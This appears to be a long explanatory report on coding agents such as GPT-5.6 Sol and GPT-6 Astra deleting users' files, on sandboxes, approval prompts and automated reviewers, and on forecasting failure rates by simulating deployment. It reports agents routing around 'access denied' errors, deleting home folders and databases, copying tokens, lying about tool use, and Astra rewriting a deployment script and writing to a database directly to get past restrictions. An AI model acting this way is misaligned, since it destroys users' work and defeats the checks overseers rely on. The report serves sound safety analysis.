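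*Harness-S* (2026) offers some support for both ideas. When a model fails in its usual harness, the method searches several modified versions of the harness for a success and trains the model on it. The resulting model outperformed one trained on a fixed mixture of harnesses when researchers moved both models to Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent harness. But it scored lower there than in the harness it had trained in.

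### What varied training leaves out

Researchers use "environment" to mean different things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts at the same benchmark, adding tasks that follow the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. It argues that agents often fail badly when the rules change. The fictional worlds in *PhantomEnvironments* contain different facts, but the agent searches them all in the same way. Success in those worlds is therefore weak evidence that an agent trained on Linux would handle a Windows junction correctly.

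Most of these experiments also reward finishing the task, which can make agents less safe. The KwaiKAT team introduces faults so that the model learns to keep working instead of stopping at the first failure. This is useful when a download times out, but when the failure is an "access denied" message, the right response may be to stop and ask.

An agent that has learned to work around every obstacle could score well in unfamiliar environments and also do more damage in them. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its instructions more often than GPT-5.5 partly because it was more persistent, and OpenAI saw stronger effects when the instructions emphasized persistence. It did not link the overstepping to training with artificial faults.

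### Adding a user to the container

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during their work. To correct this in training, OpenAI had a model play a user who made conflicting edits while the agent was working, and rewarded the agent if it did not undo them. One would expect the original problem in an agent that had always trained alone, although OpenAI did not name a cause.

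The earlier example shows why such a reward can work. Suppose the untracked files now belong to a user, and any attempt that deletes them gets a reward of 0. This applies to four attempts, even though three of them fixed the bug. The one careful attempt that succeeded gets an advantage of about +2.6. The advantages now sum to −1.5 for the deleting attempts and +1.5 for the careful ones, so training discourages deletion, which it previously encouraged.

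OpenAI measured the result with the overwrite test described earlier. It later added a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long run while keeping the changes made by the simulated user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report results from both tests, where a score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
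|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (later 0.88) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |

Scores in the first column improved a lot between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. But as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a score of 88% still means failure in 12% of the test cases. The test cases are much riskier than ordinary work, so 12% is not an everyday accident rate.

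Training does not explain all of the improvement. The score had already risen from 0.66 to 0.70 before Codex-Max, the first model for which OpenAI described the simulated user. The biggest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, plus new instructions in the command-line version of Codex that tell the agent to discuss conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI later disclosed that it had tested earlier models with additional cautionary instructions of this kind. It trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, which may be why Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5.

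A model can also avoid destroying a user's work by getting very little done. On OpenAI's combined measure, which requires the model both to avoid such damage and to finish the task, GPT-5.5 and Sol each scored only 0.44.

The training seems to have taught GPT-5.3-Codex a narrow skill. The model scored 0.88 on the first test but preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases on the second, although both involve protecting someone else's changes. OpenAI then trained its agents to separate their own changes from the user's after long runs, and the next model scored 0.53. If learning to protect edits during a task barely helps an agent protect them during a clean-up, it may not help the agent protect a cloud database or a home folder either.

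### Does richer training reduce harmful mistakes?

The Codex scores make it plausible that adding something valuable to a training container reduces the damage an agent does to that kind of thing, but they don't prove it, because successive models differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment would train two copies of one model, one with the simulated user and one without, and run both with the same instructions.

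Results for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, suggest that training can have broader effects. OpenAI changed the training data and how behaviour was graded, and taught the model what common sense looks like in an agent's work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Without special instructions, Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. Destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero.

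OpenAI built some other tests only after it had finished training Astra. In one, the agent runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is better evidence of general caution than the overwrite scores are, because Astra could not have practised on the test. It does not show that richer environments produced the caution, since OpenAI changed so much else at the same time. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its own coding tasks, Astra's behaviour raised fewer than half as many severe warnings as Sol's, but Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

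Instructions can achieve some of the same effect without new training. When OpenAI gave the models a policy listing the actions that required a user's approval, Sol's rate of destructive actions in the workplace tests also fell to zero. Its overall rate of unwanted outcomes was still 8.0%, compared with 3.0% for Astra.

A familiar environment could make an agent more dangerous if it leads the agent to assume that nothing is at stake. OpenAI suggests that some careless behaviour may come from models mistakenly believing they are in a toy environment. A rented Linux server with bash, git and one project folder looks much like a training container, even if it holds a company's only customer records. An agent would probably make fewer technical errors there than on an unfamiliar Windows laptop, but it might also delete files more readily. Researchers could test this by putting the same valuable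 files on both machines and comparing how many the agent deletes.

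## Does a sandbox prevent mistakes or only limit their damage?

A sandbox mainly limits damage. An agent in a sandbox can still try to delete the wrong folder, but the operating system blocks the deletion if the folder is outside the permitted area. Whether the agent then makes fewer mistakes depends on how it responds to the block, and the few published figures on this are mixed. A sandbox does little to protect a remote database if the agent has a working password for it.

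### What the operating system blocks

OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, describes two layers of control. The sandbox mode sets what commands can technically do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask the user first. By default, commands can change files only in the project folder and in temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and they have no network access. Codex asks the user before running a command that needs more access. For folders without version control, where changes are harder to undo, it recommends a read-only mode.

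The HOME mistake behind the July deletions shows what the sandbox does. Suppose Ann keeps a project in `/Users/ann/project`, and the agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` in the belief that HOME is a temporary folder:

1. Codex starts the command under limits that the operating system enforces, using a feature called Seatbelt on a Mac or a program called bubblewrap on Linux.
2. The shell replaces `$HOME` with `/Users/ann`, and `rm` tries to delete everything there.
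3. The operating system refuses to delete files outside the project, and `rm` carries on with the next one.
4. Inside the project folder, the deletions succeed, because the agent has permission to change those files. The exception is the `.git` folder, which Codex makes read-only, so the saved history survives.
5. The harness adds the error messages to the prompt, and the agent can read what happened.

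Ann loses any work in the project that git had not saved, but keeps everything else. If HOME really had pointed to a folder in `/tmp`, the same command would have deleted only that folder. The operating system checks where each file actually is, so the agent's mistaken belief makes no difference. A person asked to approve the command would see the same text wherever HOME pointed.

Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it is off until the user turns it on. It covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for editing files follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. The sandbox is not available on native Windows. On other systems, if a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, although administrators can make it refuse to start instead.

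Running the agent on a separate cloud machine isolates it more cleanly. Codex cloud uses containers on machines that OpenAI manages. During set-up, the container can use the network and any passwords or keys the user supplied. Codex then removes those secrets before starting the agent, which normally has no internet access.

| | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Code's sandbox on the user's computer | Codex cloud |
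|---|---|---|---|
| Active by default | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders, plus any the user adds | Inside the container |
| What commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer | Only what is in the container |
| Network | Off | Closed until someone approves an address | Off after set-up |

The difference in read access matters because exposing data is also a harmful mistake. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the default Codex mode as able to read anywhere, and Anthropic warns that its own default leaves saved credentials readable. An agent on a cloud machine cannot expose a private key that exists only on the user's laptop.

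Both products also let users remove the protections. OpenAI says full access in Codex removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Claude Code's equivalent, bypass permissions mode, removes the prompts, so a user who has not set up a sandbox or container has neither protection. Full access is less risky inside a container, because the agent can change only what the container holds or can reach. OpenAI recommends it there when the container is the intended boundary.

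### Attempts, blocks and damage

Strictly speaking, a blocked deletion is not a harmful mistake, because nothing is lost. To separate the agent's behaviour from the sandbox's effect, the harm formula needs to count attempts:

expected harm per run = *a* × [(1 − *b*) + *b* × *w*] × *S*

Here *a* is the probability that the agent attempts a harmful action during a run, and *b* is the share of attempts that the sandbox blocks. *w* is the probability that, after a block, the agent causes the same damage in another way that its permissions allow. *S* is the average damage from a successful attempt.

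In the earlier invented example of bad deletions, the expected harm was $10 per run. If a sandbox blocks 90% of the deletions and the agent always gives up after a block, the expected harm falls to $1. If the agent causes the same damage by another route after half of the blocks, it falls only to $5.50. The agent makes the same number of initial attempts in both cases, so the sandbox reduces the losses without making the agent more careful.

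A block can lower *a* only by making the agent more cautious for the rest of the run. The error message is added to the prompt but does not change the model, so the next run starts without it unless the harness saves a note or the developer later trains the model on a record of the run.

### How agents react to a refusal

In the Auto-review mode of OpenAI's Codex, a second agent decides whether the first may act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed a review. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

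Seven cases are too few to establish a rate, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials. In the "access denied" tests described earlier, however, GPT-5.6 Sol usually looked for a way around the barrier. The difference may be because Auto-review explains its refusals, while an ordinary permission error only reports a failure. But the models and tasks also differed, so a fair comparison would give one model both kinds of message.

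When an action fails, the alternative an agent chooses can be worse than the original plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions before they run, stopped the attempt.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to complete tasks has an incentive to treat a boundary as one more obstacle, which is why OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent. Both companies also limit repeated attempts. Codex ends the run after several denials, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

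### Databases and cloud accounts

A database server handles a deletion command from a container the same way it handles one from an administrator's laptop. If the password is valid and the account has permission to delete, the server deletes the data, even if the container is standardized and disposable.

Default network limits help until the agent has to use the database. Most database programs cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an approved address, because they don't use the channel the sandbox uses to filter traffic. To let the agent work on live data, a user therefore has to open a connection or add a connector, a tool that links the agent to an outside service. Codex always asks for approval before a connector call that the tool's description marks as destructive, but this works only if the developer has labelled the tool correctly.

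Narrow credentials limit damage on the server itself. If PocketOS's token had been limited to web domains, as the company intended, the agent's request to delete the database would have failed. The permissions an agent grants also need to be checked. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

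Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real token, while software outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to approved addresses. This would make it harder for an agent to copy a usable token to another computer, as Sol did in one of OpenAI's examples. But the agent can still use the token in those requests, so it could delete a database if the token allows it.

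Read-only accounts suit jobs such as compiling a sales report. They rule out deletions and wrong edits, although the agent could still put customer records in a report that outsiders can read. An agent that corrects invoices needs write access, but the database can limit that access to the invoice table.

For jobs that need broad write access, backups matter most. Bruno Lemos lost a production database to Sol in July, but he had backed it up by hand an hour earlier, according to the Chinese news report *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026). He therefore lost at most about an hour of changes. If a company backs up its data every *T* hours and a deletion is equally likely at any moment, it loses *T*/2 hours of changes on average, which is 12 hours for daily backups and 30 minutes for hourly ones. If the agent's credentials also allow it to delete the backups, both copies can disappear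 together, as they did at PocketOS.

An undo function would do the same job for files the sandbox lets the agent change. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user asked for deleted files to go to the Recycle Bin by default and for a preview before large deletions. The user also wanted the Stop button to end the running command and any programs it has started.

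### OpenAI's changes after the July deletions

In the July statement on the deletions, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company would update the developer message (instructions that the harness sends to the model), steer more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the harness. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes these measures. Sottiaux also promised a detailed post-mortem within days.

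No post-mortem from OpenAI has turned up, but two second-hand accounts describe later changes. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarizes a follow-up by Sottiaux, which gave the same cause as before. OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions and added safety training.

Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which cites The Decoder, reports that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI removed a way for users to turn on full access by accident. If that is right, some of the people who lost files may not have knowingly chosen to work without protection.

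In the formula, the new instructions and training should lower *a*, while the target check and removing accidental full access should raise *b*. Neither account includes how many users lost files or how well the changes worked. Sottiaux called the deletions extremely rare but gave no rate.

Codex became stricter in another way by the end of August. Vaughan reports that from version 0.150.0, the Linux sandbox blocks access to a path when it cannot tell whether the rules allow it, whereas earlier versions could let such access through. OpenAI's *Permissions* still lists full access as an option but advises users to choose it only when they intend to grant it. OpenAI describes a configuration for its own staff that allows only the read-only and project-folder modes.

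These changes may do little to prevent other kinds of mistakes. In a complaint about Codex 0.166.0, a later version, lasertiger said that GPT-6 Sol damaged a server after being told to reboot it.

### Prompts, friction and supervision

In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 actions, or one in 14, needed review. In manual mode, each would have interrupted a person, often for an ordinary network request or a simple script. Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways users respond. Some switch to full access, and some approve commands they don't understand. Others write broad rules, such as allowing every command that begins with `python`, which permits almost anything because a Python program can delete files or send data.

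The user who reported losing 240 GB on Windows had turned on full access because Codex could create files in the sandbox only by running Python scripts. A sandbox that blocks too much routine work can therefore leave users less protected than a looser one would.

Anthropic's figures suggest that users commonly bypass permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The figures do not show how many of those sessions ran in a container, where bypassing the prompts is less risky.

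Companies can reduce friction by cutting unnecessary approval prompts. On 7 July 2026, three days before Matt Shumer lost a home folder, OpenAI added an approval mode to Codex that treats reading and writing differently. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* that teams doing code reviews had been choosing broader approval modes just to avoid prompts for reading files.

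Approval prompts also protect less than they seem to. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, probably in most cases because the command is safe. To find out what happens when it isn't, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. People may be more careful on their own computers, since the testers were working on a test project and had nothing of their own at stake.

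Auto mode also did better in real use, though this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

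Automatic review gives people fewer occasions to check what the agent is doing. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in Auto-review than in manual mode. No published study appears to have measured whether people supervise less because they feel protected. In Anthropic's test, human review would have added little to auto mode. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

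People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about preferences rather than safety, but asking people to approve a plan at least gets them to read it.

Feeling protected could also change how much people use agents and what they use them for. If a company runs ten times as many tasks because it trusts its sandbox, a 90% reduction in harm per run leaves the total harm unchanged. In Anthropic's data, team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit only about 25% more code changes. A change in the kind of work could matter more, because a user who has seen a sandbox protect a laptop for months may give the agent the login for a live database, which the sandbox does not protect.

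## How well do failure rates measured in test environments predict those in real use?

Failure rates from ordinary tests are poor estimates of the rates in real use, because testers usually choose difficult tasks and run them on near-identical machines. OpenAI has made better estimates by replaying samples of real conversations with a new model before releasing it. Its forecasts for ChatGPT were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, although a few were much further off. These forecasts did not cover harmful mistakes on users' own computers.

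### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs in one image without a harmful mistake. If *p* is the true probability of a harmful mistake in a run, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>

When *p* is 0.1%, this comes to about 5%, and it is lower for any higher rate. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For other numbers of clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit as the full calculation.

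The limit applies only to that image and the kinds of task tested. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the testers notice every harmful mistake. If they notice only half, the limit rises to about 0.2%.

Now suppose that 10% of the machines in use have a condition that the image lacks, such as Windows junctions, and that the agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of its runs there. If every machine gets equal use, the overall rate is an average weighted by the share of each kind of machine:

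overall rate = 0.9 × *r* + 0.1 × 2% ≥ 0.2%

Here *r* is the rate on machines that resemble the image. Even if *r* is zero, the overall rate is 0.2%, twice the limit the test seemed to establish. A company should therefore expect at least 20 harmful mistakes in 10,000 runs. More testing in the same image would not reveal this. After 300,000 clean runs, the limit for the image would be 0.001%, but the overall rate would still be at least 0.2%.

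Testing on different machines would help much more. If the testers spread their 3,000 runs evenly over 30 machines chosen at random from those in use, they would have about a 93% chance of seeing at least one harmful mistake. If they used a different machine for every run, the chance would be above 99%.

### A bound for changed conditions

Learning theory offers a general limit on how much worse a model can do when conditions change. The standard version comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) by Shai Ben-David and co-authors. It concerns a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into two groups, such as spam and ordinary mail:

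*ε*<sub>T</sub>(*h*) ≤ *ε*<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ½ *d*<sub>HΔH</sub>(*S*, *T*) + *λ*

The classifier *h* has an error rate of *ε*<sub>S</sub> in the source *S*, its test conditions, and *ε*<sub>T</sub> in the target *T*, the conditions in which people use it.

The middle term measures how different the two sets of conditions are. Two classifiers from the family may disagree more often in the source than in the target, or less often, and the term is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve across both conditions, so it is large when none can do well in both.

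The error in real use is at most the error in the test, plus the difference between test and real conditions, plus an allowance for how incompatible the two problems are.

Applied loosely to the junction example, the bound is correct but far too high to be useful. The test error is at most 0.1%. If two models in the family disagree on every machine that has junctions and on no others, the middle term is 10%. Even with *λ* at zero, the bound is 10.1%, about 50 times the 0.2% that the example implies. It is this high because it must hold even for a model that fails every time on an unfamiliar machine.

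The theorem also fits agents badly. A classifier's answers do not affect its later inputs, but an agent's next input is the output of the command it has just run. Two agents that start on the same laptop can soon encounter different files and errors, so each has its own distribution of conditions. A family of large language models is so flexible that some pair might agree in the test image but disagree almost entirely on real machines, which would push the middle term towards its maximum of 100%. Calculating *λ* also requires knowing how often agents fail on real machines, which the bound was supposed to predict.

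### Replaying real conversations

If the trouble is that tests differ from use, one remedy is to build the test out of recorded use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method of this kind, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information.
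2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discard everything that followed.
3. The new model writes the next response.
4. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same grading on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

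The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded business accounts, Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unsafe content or conduct towards the user, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result. The list does not include deleting a user's files, so the study is evidence about the forecasting method, not about the harmful mistakes agents make on computers.

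### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of unsafe content over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts did so seven times (54%).

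The difficult prompts did a little better than that comparison suggests. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe response to the difficult prompts, so they predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of actual misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a problem that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also get a high correlation.

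A more demanding comparison is with the assumption that nothing will change. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the rates already measured for the previous model, GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by its average loss:

loss = −[*K* ln *f* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *f*)] / *N*

*N* is the number of real responses in the sample, *K* is the number that showed the misbehaviour, and *f* is the forecast rate. The loss is high when *K* would be very unlikely if the true rate were *f*.

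The results did not support the hypothesis. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher (*p* = 0.66; support required a value below 0.05). The table gives some of the forecasts, with rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
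| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 times |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 times |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 times |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 times |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times |

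The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have shown. But it predicted that invented facts would fall by half, and they rose. Common problems count heavily in this score, and the simulation would have done better than the old rate if invented facts were excluded. However, excluding the worst result afterwards would not be a fair test.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours the old rate as a forecast. The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. However, anyone using the method can't tell which group a problem belongs to until after the release.

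The forecasts were also only partly made in advance. Williams and colleagues registered a set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced it on 20 April, after improving the simulation but before seeing the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the baselines. One was a rate for invented facts copied as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better. After the corrections, the simulation still beat the rates estimated from difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047), but they do not treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

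### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4. One was the real rate, *r*. Another, *a*, came from replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The last was the forecast, *b*, which came from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

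*r* / *b* = (*r* / *a*) × (*a* / *b*)

The factor *r*/*a* compares the same model on the same mix of conversations, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. It therefore measures environment fidelity, which here includes the software that produces the responses as well as the tools. The factor *a*/*b* keeps the environment fixed and changes only the mix of conversations, which may differ because people use a new model for different things.

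The two factors can partly cancel. For example, the real rate might be 40 per 100,000, while replaying the model's own conversations gives 20 and the forecast is 30. The forecast would then be too low by a factor of only 1.3, even though the test environment alone had halved the measured rate.

Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error left, from the conversations, would have been a factor of about 2.5. The rate of calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment distorted it by a factor of at least eight.

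Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of this result was technical. They had generated the simulated responses with a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. The result does not measure how much computers matter. It is closer to the faulty graders and missing language servers described earlier, where the test equipment changed the score. It still shows that an unintended difference between the test and real use can distort a failure rate by much more than a typical change of model does.

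The repair seems to have helped. When OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations for the GPT-5.6 system card, the median error from the environment was a factor of 1.2 for unsafe content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for unsafe content, but not all of the others.

The accuracy of forecasts still depends on which conversations are replayed. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Old conversations with much weaker models thus gave roughly the right scale, and outsiders can use them to make forecasts without OpenAI's private data. They were less useful for ranking models, identifying the better of two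 in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

The failure rate in real use also changes over time. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of the variation. A forecast that is accurate for one fortnight could be wrong for the next, even if the model stays the same.

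### Simulating tools for coding agents

A chat response can be replayed from text alone, but a coding agent needs a computer to act on. Rebuilding the exact state of every file and service is often impossible. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to anticipate.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the output that the command would probably have produced. They tested it on about 120,000 recorded Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, in which GPT-5.4 had done the original work and GPT-5.5 now took the last turn. The simulator could draw on several aids:

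- It had the original session, so a repeated command could get its original answer. This also reproduced temporary failures, which matter because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.
- It had the project's code as it stood at the time, in a container, and could run commands there that needed nothing from outside.
- It could look up past commands and their outputs in a database drawn from other sessions.
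- It had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the real ending of a session and the simulated one, in random order, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A score near 50% depends on the judge as well as the simulation. OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and Sol's simulated endings passed for real 42% of the time. The agent and the sessions had also changed, so a better judge may not be the only reason for the drop.

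A more direct check is to compare failure rates in the simulation with those in real use. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, it misbehaved at rates roughly within the margin of error of those in the real sessions. This is encouraging for companies that want to forecast how a new agent will behave internally.

The container in these simulations is closer to a real machine than an ordinary benchmark image is, because it includes untracked files, such as those that `git clean -fd` deletes. But the researchers used only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, and these may be tidier than average. A copy of the project also leaves out the rest of its owner's computer, such as photographs, relocated folders and other running programs, so the simulator has to guess what a command would find there.

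### The forecast for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used the same approach before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It took recorded sessions from inside the company, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue each one, and graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers misbehaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's interests.

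The simulation predicted that Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, published before the public release, reported that the highest rate in OpenAI's chart was 0.251%, or about one task in 400.

Some later evidence agrees with the forecast. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of Sol. This is the best available check, but a loose one, because OpenAI did not publish the monitored rates alongside the forecast and some of the sessions it replayed came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol.

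People outside the company began reporting deleted home folders the day after the release. These reports are consistent with a forecast of more severe mistakes but, like other incident reports, cannot confirm the size of the predicted increase. The forecast also covered a broad class of actions, so it could indicate that Sol was more likely to overstep, but not that one common mistake would involve the HOME variable.

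OpenAI cautions against using these results as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Its engineers often run the model at the highest reasoning settings, on the company's own code, with monitoring. The simulation did not sample use by, for example, a hobbyist running the model on a Mac with full access switched on.

OpenAI could not fairly compare its ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates because it changed the simulation too much after publishing them. It now relies more on comparing one simulation with another. If a flaw in the environment halves the measured rate for both the old model and the new one, the ratio between the two rates is still correct. This makes the direction of a change more trustworthy, but it does not show how many failures to expect.

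### Difficult tests and ordinary work

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* includes both kinds of measurement for the same two models and shows how much they can differ. The workplace tests described earlier contained deliberate traps, while the simulation replayed 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from inside OpenAI.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol ÷ Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcomes in workplace tests | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
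| The same tests, with a policy on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Actions of level 3 or above in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1 |

Sol's rate was about 140 times higher in the workplace tests than in the replayed tasks. The two measurements define failure differently, so the tests' difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. Even so, 18.8% would be a very poor estimate of the chance of trouble in a day's coding. The measurements all show that Astra is safer, but the size of the improvement varies, and it is by far the largest in the tests with traps and no approval policy.

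The figures for Sol also show how much an estimate depends on the sample. Its rate of severe actions was 0.135% in these tasks, but 0.251% in the chart for its own release. OpenAI had changed the tasks and the list of behaviours it tracked, and either change could account for the difference.

A model can get a perfect score on a narrow test and still fail elsewhere. Astra never weakened security or got around a restriction in the workplace tests, but it did get around restrictions in the replayed tasks. In one, a safeguard allowed only the main version of the code to go live, and Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. In another, Astra was denied access to the normal route for adding test users, so it created them directly in the database. OpenAI notes that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings.

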